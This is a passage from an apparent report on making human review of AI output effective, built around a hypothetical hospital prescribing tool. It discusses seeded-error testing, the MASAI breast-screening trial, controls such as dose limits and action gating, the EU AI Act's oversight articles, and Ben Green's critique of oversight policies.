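| 80 | 14 | 1% | 1% |

Ten planted errors are too few, because doctors who meet the requirement would fail about a quarter of the time. With about 40, the chance of wrongly failing doctors and the chance of wrongly passing them both fall to roughly one in twenty. A larger difference can be detected with fewer errors. Ten are enough to tell a miss probability of 0.1 from the 0.7 in the example if doctors may miss up to three, and each kind of wrong verdict then has a chance of about 1 per cent.

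Forty errors for each doctor would be impractical. Adding 40 to the roughly 11 serious errors that a doctor already meets in a year would raise the share of her drafts with errors from about 2 to 9 per cent, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. The test would then measure how she performs at the higher error rate rather than at her usual one.

If the hospital plants two errors a year for each of its 20 doctors, it still gets 40 results a year, and the share of drafts with errors rises only to 2.6 per cent. These results measure the doctors as a group, so one doctor who misses every error could go unnoticed. The hospital would also need to look at each doctor's signing times.

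Seeded errors only measure how well people catch the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. A tenfold overdose is easy to invent and easy to spot, so a test full of them will overstate how well doctors catch errors. It is better to copy mistakes the tool has made. Errors that restart a stopped drug are especially hard to plant, because only the doctor knows which drugs she stopped without recording it. She could tell the tester privately about some of them, but that might help her remember those drugs when she sees the draft.

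The hospital also has to make sure that no seeded error reaches a patient. For example, the software can replace the altered draft with the original as soon as the doctor signs or rejects it, before the pharmacist sees anything. If that replacement could fail unnoticed, the test would create a new hazard, and restoring the draft would belong on the list of critical tasks.

Gaube and colleagues point out that error detection works as oversight only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions are effective. Seeded errors test the first two conditions, but not whether the clinical lead can suspend the tool. To test that, the hospital needs a drill in which the lead orders the suspension and someone times how long it takes for the last ward to stop receiving drafts.

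### Removing a human reading: the MASAI trial

An organisation can use estimates of miss probability to predict what would happen if it dropped a check. A randomised trial can measure the effect directly, and the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening came close to doing so. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. Women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, and about half of them had this standard reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score and the suspicious areas the software had marked.

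| | Standard reading | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 per 1,000 | 6.4 per 1,000 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 per 1,000 | 1.55 per 1,000 |

With AI, the radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are a better test of safety than the number of cancers found. They include cancers that the readers missed, whereas some cancers that screening finds grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more,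 and the results ruled out anything above about 18 per cent.

This is strong evidence that breast screening programmes like these can drop most second readings if they add suitable software. It doesn't show how much the second reading matters by itself, because the researchers removed a radiologist and added an AI system at the same time, and no group had one radiologist and no AI. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test removing the last human check.

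The second radiologist and the software both worked from the same image. The hospital's closest equivalent is a pharmacist checking doses against a record that software can also read. Software can't replace the doctor's comparison in the same way, because no record lists the drugs she stopped on purpose.

The hospital would also struggle to repeat the trial. Missed breast cancers usually show up eventually, and the researchers followed the women for two years to count them. But if the AI restarts a blood thinner and the patient bleeds at home, the bleed may look like an unlucky reaction to a regular medicine. The hospital would also have too few errors for a reliable comparison. Suppose it dropped the nurse's check for a random half of its patients for a year. It would expect 21 serious errors in that half and 14 in the other. Even if staff found every error, a gap of that size often arises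 by chance. If they found only one in ten, they would be comparing about two errors with one.

### New model versions

Each of these measurements applies to one version of the AI, one workload and one group of reviewers. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide when to repeat such testing for AI agents in drug development. They want organisations to test human review as part of the workflow, and not to rate a use as low-risk just because a person is involved. Under their proposal, how closely to monitor an agent and which changes call for new tests depend on its autonomy, how easily people can reverse or trace its actions, and the possible harm to patients.

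Burugupalli and colleagues rate an agent by both what its designers intend and what it could do with its tools and passwords if a control failed. On that view, giving an agent access to a live database is a reason to look at its reviewers again, even if nobody plans to let it change anything there. They developed their framework from 113 published sources and 18 expert interviews and applied it to four workflows, but it still needs testing to see whether different assessors reach the same conclusions.

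FDA's example of an improved lesion-detection algorithm helps test whether a better model is a reason to measure the review step again. The screen stays the same in the example, so a short human factors statement is enough. The sample statement Fiala and Maiorana presented is two paragraphs long and concludes that no further risk controls are necessary.

Suppose patients have 1,000 lesions, and doctors never overlook one that the software flags. The old algorithm fails to flag 100 lesions, and doctors find half of those unaided, so they miss 50. The new algorithm fails to flag only 50. If the doctors still find half, they miss 25. They may become less watchful now that unflagged lesions are rarer, but even if they found only one in ten, they would miss 45. Patients are better off as long as the doctors find any of the unflagged lesions, and no worse off if they find none.

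The result is different if the doctors were very good to begin with. If they missed only one in ten of the 100 lesions that the old algorithm left unflagged, they missed 10. If the improved algorithm leaves 50 unflagged but makes the doctors less careful, so that they miss three in ten, they miss 15. Halving the AI's errors harms patients only if the reviewers' miss probability more than doubles, which is impossible for reviewers who already miss at least half of the errors but quite possible for excellent ones. An organisation with a strong review step is therefore at greater risk from a better model than one whose reviewers were already missing most errors.

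Reviewers can also miss a larger share of unflagged lesions without becoming less careful. The lesions that the new algorithm leaves unflagged may be the flattest and faintest, which doctors also find hard to see. Their miss rate would then rise because the algorithm had already flagged the easier lesions.

In addition to the human factors statement, FDA's rule for this type of software, which is in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection of AI laws, requires tests of the algorithm by itself and clinical performance tests that cover lesion detection and adverse events. A clinical test in which doctors use the new version would show whether they miss fewer lesions overall.

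FDA's example is therefore a reasonable rule for paperwork, but it would be a poor one for deciding when a hospital should retest its reviewers, because the screen can stay the same while the errors they have to catch become rarer, harder to spot or both. The prescribing hospital should collect the new version's mistakes during testing and use them as its next seeded errors. It would be sensible to wait a few weeks before planting them, since doctors may be unusually careful with a new version at first.

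### More work and different reviewers

The software company's thinning reviews suggest that a rise in volume can do more damage than a new model. The hospital's doctors already have time to read only one draft in three. If the number of prescriptions doubles and the time stays the same, they can read one in six, and their probability of missing an error rises from 0.7 to 0.85. Serious errors reaching patients would rise from 28 to 68 a year, although the number of patients would only double. That assumes the pharmacists and nurses get enough extra time to keep up, which is optimistic. The hospital can foresee this without seeded errors by comparing the time that the reviews need with the time on the rota before it extends the tool to another ward.

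A change of reviewers is another reason to measure again. Doctors on a new ward may know less about the tool's typical mistakes, and less experienced people tend to follow wrong advice more often. But people also review differently as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had reached about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

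Part of that difference may come from the kind of person who keeps using the tool. Still, it suggests that many users stop approving each action and watch for trouble instead. If so, an organisation that went on measuring approvals would be studying a check that its most active users had largely abandoned. It would need to test how often those users interrupt the agent when it does something harmful.

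A supplier may update the model without telling the hospital, or doctors may gradually spend less time on each draft. The hospital can detect such changes by spreading its 40 seeded errors through the year. Ten each quarter are enough to show within three months that the doctors' miss probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.7, but detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 with any confidence would take the full year's results.

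## Protecting the critical review steps

Suppose the seeded errors confirm that the hospital's doctors miss 70 per cent of serious errors. Process safety engineers would try several other things before the responses a manager might choose, such as a training course or an on-screen message telling doctors to check carefully.

### The order of controls

When analysts find that a person could fail at a critical task, the Energy Institute recommends considering five kinds of remedy in a set order taken from HSE. The AI examples in the table and some of the industrial ones are illustrations.

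| Control | On an industrial site | In AI review |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Use a chemical that doesn't burn | Give an agent a copy of the database instead of the live one |
| Remove the reliance on a person | Install a more reliable automatic system | Have ordinary software reject any dose above a fixed maximum |
| Add a barrier against the consequences | Build a wall around a tank to contain a spill | Delay an agent's payments for an hour so that somebody can cancel them |
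| Make the failure physically or technically impossible | Fit interlocked keys that let operators open valves only in the right order | Block a new model version until the test results are on file |
| Improve working conditions | Improve the lighting, allow more time, train staff | Show the patient's record beside the draft, allow more time, train staff |

The first few controls work even when nobody is paying attention. For example, an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, whereas a clearer screen helps only if the user looks at it. The Energy Institute adds that a site should not rely on the actions of individuals alone to control a major hazard. Many people would describe having a "human in the loop" as relying on individuals in this way.

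Analysts use the order to decide what to consider first, but an earlier control isn't always better. If the hospital stopped the AI from drafting any prescription with a blood thinner, doctors would write those by hand and make errors of their own. New controls can also fail in new ways. The Energy Institute gives the example of an automated system that needs maintenance, which people can get wrong. The contractor who muted the interaction warnings made this kind of mistake.

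The fourth control is harder to apply to reviewing than to valves. An interlock can detect a valve's position, but software can't detect whether a doctor has compared anything, only that she has opened a record, scrolled to the end or typed a number. It can therefore stop her from finishing the review without signing, but it can only make skipping the comparison less convenient.

### Why training and reminders come last

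Slips and lapses mostly happen in familiar tasks that well-trained people do without concentrating, as HSE explains in its guidance on human failure. Training can't eliminate them, and more practice may make the task more automatic. HSE prefers redesigning the task or the equipment. If a doctor sometimes clicks "approve all" by accident, the hospital can remove the button. If a phone call makes her lose her place in a list of medicines, the screen can mark the lines she has already confirmed.

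HSE also warns against assuming that highly motivated staff won't make unintentional errors. Reminders to be careful rely on that assumption, and reviewers soon stop noticing a reminder that appears on every draft.

Training is more useful against mistakes of judgement. The EDPS's report on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025*, cites research in which people who encountered a system's failures during training were less prone to automation bias. A course for the doctors should therefore include wrong drafts that the tool has produced.

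Even a very good course would do little for this hospital, because most of the missed errors are in unread drafts. If the course halved the share of errors that doctors miss in the drafts they do read, serious errors reaching patients would fall only from 28 a year to about 27.

### Holding the output until someone has reviewed it

The hospital's software already holds each prescription until a doctor signs it, but she can still sign it without reading it. A stronger hold would require some evidence that she reviewed the prescription. For example, the signature button could stay inactive until she had opened the latest kidney results and confirmed each medicine separately.

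Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar hold for AI agents, which they call "action gating". The agent can't take a consequential step until the user has explicitly verified it. The screen may also offer several options, so the user has to choose between them instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. They don't report how many errors this design catches.

A hold doesn't give the doctors more time, and they can properly review only nine of the day's 27 prescriptions. If the hold forced them to make full comparisons, 18 prescriptions would be waiting at the end of the first day and 36 at the end of the second. The doctors would more likely click through the confirmations so that patients could go home, and the hospital would have a more detailed record of checks they hadn't done.

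Mandatory double checks at the children's hospital had a similar weakness, since they were not significantly associated with fewer errors. A hospital should therefore free up the missing 90 minutes of doctors' time before it makes the hold stricter, or apply the hold only to as many drafts as doctors have time to read.

Any hold also needs a way to release urgent cases. The intensive care project's idea of allowing a drug at once and flagging it for immediate review would work here too. A doctor could release an urgent prescription by giving a reason, and the software would move it to the top of the pharmacist's list.

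### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer

Automation bias arises partly because reviewers who see the AI's answer first may fit the evidence to it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "pre-commitment", in which reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. The EDPS notes that some radiology workflows already encourage this.

Kunar's experiments with computer cues give some support to forming an opinion first, but people don't always keep that opinion. The dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues first answered on their own, but often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

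Even with this problem, pre-commitment also leaves both answers on record, so software can flag the difference for another person, and an auditor can count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one.

People may not like measures that protect these steps. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users tend to prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much over systems that reduce this overreliance. A hospital that chose between two screens by asking doctors which they liked better could pick the one that lets more errors through.

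The main drawback is time, because a doctor who writes a whole prescription before she sees the draft has already done the work the AI was supposed to save. It would be quicker to ask her only for information the AI lacks. Before opening the draft, she could list the drugs she stopped on purpose, and ordinary software could then check that none of them is in it. At 30 seconds a patient, this would take 83 hours a year. She would also have to recall the drugs before seeing a tidy list that could lead her to think they belonged there.

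### Reasons for agreeing, and explanations from the AI

If a reviewer has to explain a rejection but not an approval, approving is the easier choice. An organisation can remove this difference by requiring a reason for both. Mitchell and colleagues suggest "reasoning probes", which are short questions, such as what assumption an approval rests on, asked at high-stakes moments. They report no test results for this proposal.

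Reviewers who must write a comment on each draft can paste the same sentence every time. A doctor who writes "clinically appropriate" under 500 drafts has shown nothing about how she reviewed them. A better requirement is to enter a fact that she can find only by looking. When a dose depends on the kidneys, for example, the software could require her to type in the latest kidney result and then check her entry against the laboratory's figure. A correct entry would show that she had looked at the result, though not that she had thought about what it meant. At 20 seconds per draft, this would add about 56 hours a year across the 10,000 drafts, so it makes sense to ask only about drugs where the result matters.

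Another common suggestion is to have the AI explain its answer. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Some received software recommendations with various kinds of explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate.

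Other research is mixed on whether explanations reduce over-reliance. The EDPS cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations could increase it, and a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) which suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce it. Both results could hold if explanations help when they make an answer easier to check and do harm when they only make it more convincing. For example, a draft that wrongly restarts a blood thinner could come with the true and convincing explanation that the drug is one of the patient's regular medicines.

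### Limits on cases per hour

Limiting the number of cases per reviewer protects the time each review needs. If a draft takes five minutes to review, a doctor should review at most 12 an hour, and fewer to allow for breaks. The limit should depend on the kind of case. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. Likewise, a draft with two medicines takes less time to review than one with twelve.

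Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to compare welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and produce debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but internal targets rewarded the number issued, and the EDPS reports that many employees processed them without proper review. The case is good evidence that volume targets can undermine a review, but we can't tell from it how many errors limiting volume would prevent.

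We estimate that another 90 minutes a day at the hospital would take about 550 hours of doctors' time a year. If it cut serious errors from 28 to 4, preventing each one would take about 23 hours. But if doctors miss four in ten errors when they read a draft, the total would fall from 32 to 16, and preventing each one would take about 34 hours.

A limit doesn't ensure that reviewers use the time it allows. A doctor could sign a draft in four seconds and spend the rest of the five minutes on other work, so the hospital would still need to check signing times and whether doctors catch seeded errors. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and shifts, and rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, which may help preserve their skills as well as their attention.

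### Dropping low-value approvals

If the hospital can't find another 90 minutes for review, it can spend the existing 45 on the riskiest drafts. The doctors now read one draft in three, more or less at random. Suppose a simple rule selects the riskiest third, such as prescriptions for children or with insulin or blood thinners, and that this third contains 60 per cent of both kinds of serious error. If the doctors read only those drafts, they would miss all the errors in the other drafts (40 per cent of the total) and a tenth of the errors in the drafts they read (6 per cent of the total). The probability of missing a serious error would fall from 0.7 to 0.46, and the number of serious errors reaching patients would fall from 28 to about 18.

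The hospital would have to admit that no doctor reviews the other two-thirds. That is already true, but a signature now hides it. The hospital would also be wise to review a few of those drafts at random, because the rule for choosing risky drafts may be wrong. The EDPS warns that when people examine only a sample of cases, errors that affect a particular group can go unnoticed.

A similar approach works for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues propose specifying what an agent may do without approval, so that users can save their attention for decisions that need judgement. The programmer who faces 200 requests a day has time to judge 30. If the other 170 only read files or change a test copy, she can let the agent do so without asking. The choice should depend on what could go wrong, not on how often she has approved similar requests, because a command she has approved 500 times could still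 delete the live database the next time.

Another way to reduce interruptions is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes at once, so the user can see how they fit together. This only works for changes she can still reverse, and in a long batch she may miss a dangerous change among many harmless ones.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) looked at how reviewers experience a requirement to check AI output. In four workshops, people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for points the AI had wrongly awarded, using what they knew of its weaknesses, or to concentrate on borderline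 cases.

Some workshop participants liked to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This is a good reason not to leave the choice of cases entirely to the reviewer, because those tests may not contain the errors. Participants gave their opinions of each approach in the workshops, but there was no comparison of how many grading errors each one caught.

### Authority to refuse

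A reviewer can find an error and still be unable to correct it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

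Reviewers may also follow their employer's wishes without being ordered to. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system built to reduce discrimination, some from a system without that protection, and some received no recommendations. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Telling reviewers that they may refuse is therefore not enough if refusing would harm them or their employer.

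Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving an output and that organisations remove targets for output volume. An organisation can also count how often managers reverse a refusal, and ask why, to check whether reviewers have real authority to refuse.

Doctors also need time in their schedules to reject drafts. If a doctor can sign a draft in seconds but needs ten minutes to write a replacement by hand, a busy doctor has a strong reason to accept the draft. Replacing all 220 drafts with serious errors would take only 37 hours a year across the hospital. The bigger problem would be doctors replacing drafts that were right, which would make patients wait longer for their medicines.

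### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these protections compulsory for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit or law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

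- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents certain risks, and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

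The duty about automation bias is weak by the standards of process safety because it relies on awareness, which ranks with training at the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. A provider could meet it with a warning in the manual while the screen still showed the AI's answer first. The duty to provide a stop button is stronger because it requires working equipment. The requirement that reviewers have authority is also stronger, and would have helped the Polish advisers.

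The Act doesn't specify much about how to design these protections. The law professor Anne Lauber-Rönsberg makes this point in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of the 2025 seminar that produced the framework by Gaube and colleagues. The provider has to decide which protections to build in and which to leave to the deployer.

Compliance will also be difficult to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses Article 14 as its main example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily address. An inspector can press a stop button to see whether it works, but can't detect automation bias from a single decision, because a reviewer who agreed with the AI may simply have thought it was right. Seeded errors would let the inspector measure how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

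Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not apply in some of the settings where a false match would do most harm.

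The more independent the two people are, the more the second one adds. Suppose each would miss 30 per cent of false matches alone. If their misses were unrelated, 9 per cent of false matches would get past both. With high dependence, THERP's formula gives almost 20 per cent. Two officers could verify a match separately and still be dependent because both began with the software's suggested name.

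None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A prescribing tool would probably fall under the later date if it counted as a medical device. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank FPF also lists a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

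### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, thinks that laws of this kind can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). The evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require, so he concludes that the policies create a false sense of security. A government agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check its output, and when the algorithm harms somebody, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

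Green doesn't think more training would solve the problem. In an interview quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he pointed out that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

IBM's Watson for Oncology illustrates the second flaw. The system recommended cancer treatments to doctors, and some recommendations were unsafe or incorrect. The EDPS reports that the providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

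Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

One reply is that people's ability to oversee AI varies a great deal from task to task. The people who reviewed default judgments caught most of the AI's mistakes, but most of the doctors in Biro's experiment did not deal adequately with wrong drafts. A general claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too strong. But this variation also supports Green's demand for evidence, because nobody can tell in advance how well people will oversee AI on a new task.

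Langer and colleagues offer a second reply, that organisations can make oversight effective only by repeatedly evaluating and improving it. If an agency had to prove that oversight worked before using a system, it might reject one whose reviewers would have become good with practice. But errors would harm patients or claimants while the reviewers improved. A hospital can avoid much of that harm by first running a trial in which the AI drafts prescriptions that nobody uses and doctors review copies containing known errors. The doctors may still miss a larger share of errors in real use, when the wards are busy.

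Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that human oversight is only one of its requirements. Oversight under Article 14 is meant in particular for risks that remain after the provider has met the others, so the law doesn't permit a provider to build a bad system and rely on a person to correct it. That is a fair account of the law, but organisations may still rely on reviewers in this way because adding a reviewer is easier than building a better model.

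The second flaw Green identifies seems harder to address than the first. Even if the hospital's doctors caught 30 per cent of serious errors, a manager could truthfully say that a doctor signs every prescription, and most people would take this to mean that a doctor checks it.

### No credit for a check that can't be made reliable

A safety case could let the hospital count a review step only at the miss probability it has measured in working conditions. If the hospital can't make the step reliable, or hasn't measured its miss probability, the calculation would assume that the step misses every error.

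Suppose the hospital's target is no more than 30 serious errors a year. If it counts the doctor's check at 0.7, the estimate is 28 and the tool passes. If it gives her check no credit, the estimate is 40 and the tool fails. To meet the target, the hospital then has to improve the AI, add an automatic limit on doses or find time for reviews, because her signature alone isn't enough.

The Energy Institute advises against relying on individuals alone, and this rule extends that advice to AI review. HSE also warns against giving precise probabilities of human failure without documenting the assumptions and data behind them.

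The hospital can keep the check without giving it credit, and it still has a reason to improve it, because it can claim credit once it has evidence. Suppose it gives the doctors more time and they then miss seven of 40 seeded errors, or 17.5 per cent. Doctors with a true miss rate of 30 per cent would do that well or better about 6 per cent of the time. A cautious safety case would therefore use 30 per cent, which gives an estimate of 12 errors a year instead of seven.

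### Protections for the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse

The hospital can now choose protections for its three checks, starting with the controls that depend least on attention.

| Check | Main weakness | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Only she can catch a restarted drug, and she has no time to read most drafts | Record stopped drugs when she stops them; list them again before the draft opens; read the riskiest third of drafts |
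| Pharmacist | Losing this check would currently do the most harm, and the doctor's signature may influence it | Automatic dose limits before the pharmacist's review; a hold on every prescription; a limit on cases per hour |
| Nurse | The patient may be waiting to leave, and needless warnings can frighten people off drugs they need | A list that marks every change; time to discuss the changes; authority to delay the discharge and call the pharmacist |

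The best protection for the doctor's review comes days earlier, when she stops a drug in the hospital's software. Before saving the change, the software can require her to record whether the patient should restart the drug at home. The AI can then leave the drug out of the draft if the patient shouldn't restart it, and the pharmacist and the nurse can see her decision. This won't work when she stops a drug by telling a nurse in the corridor, so she should also list stopped drugs before the draft opens.

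For the pharmacist's check, automatic limits would reject doses too high for the patient's age or kidney function. Some patients need unusual doses, so a pharmacist would need to be able to override a limit and give a reason. The hold stays in place at weekends, with a pharmacist on call for urgent cases, because a prescription released without the pharmacist's review misses the most effective of the three checks.

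A similar hold on the nurse's conversation would do less good. The software can't distinguish a useful conversation from a hurried one, and patients who want to go home would press the nurse to finish. Marking what has changed would be more useful, because it would shorten the task and let her spend her time on the three new medicines instead of the seven the patient has taken for years.

Suppose recording prevents 16 of the 20 restarted drugs, and automatic limits stop half of the 200 dose errors and interactions. Even if the doctors gained no time and still missed 70 per cent of the remaining errors, the number of errors reaching patients would fall from 28 a year to about 10. If the doctors caught none, it would be 14, still well within the target of 30. These figures assume that the checks are independent and that staff don't become less careful because of the new limits.

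The dose limits would need the same care as the interaction warnings, since an update could leave them switched off. Each morning, the software could submit a test prescription with a known overdose. If the limits failed to reject it, the system would alert the chief pharmacist and hold all new drafts until someone fixed the fault.
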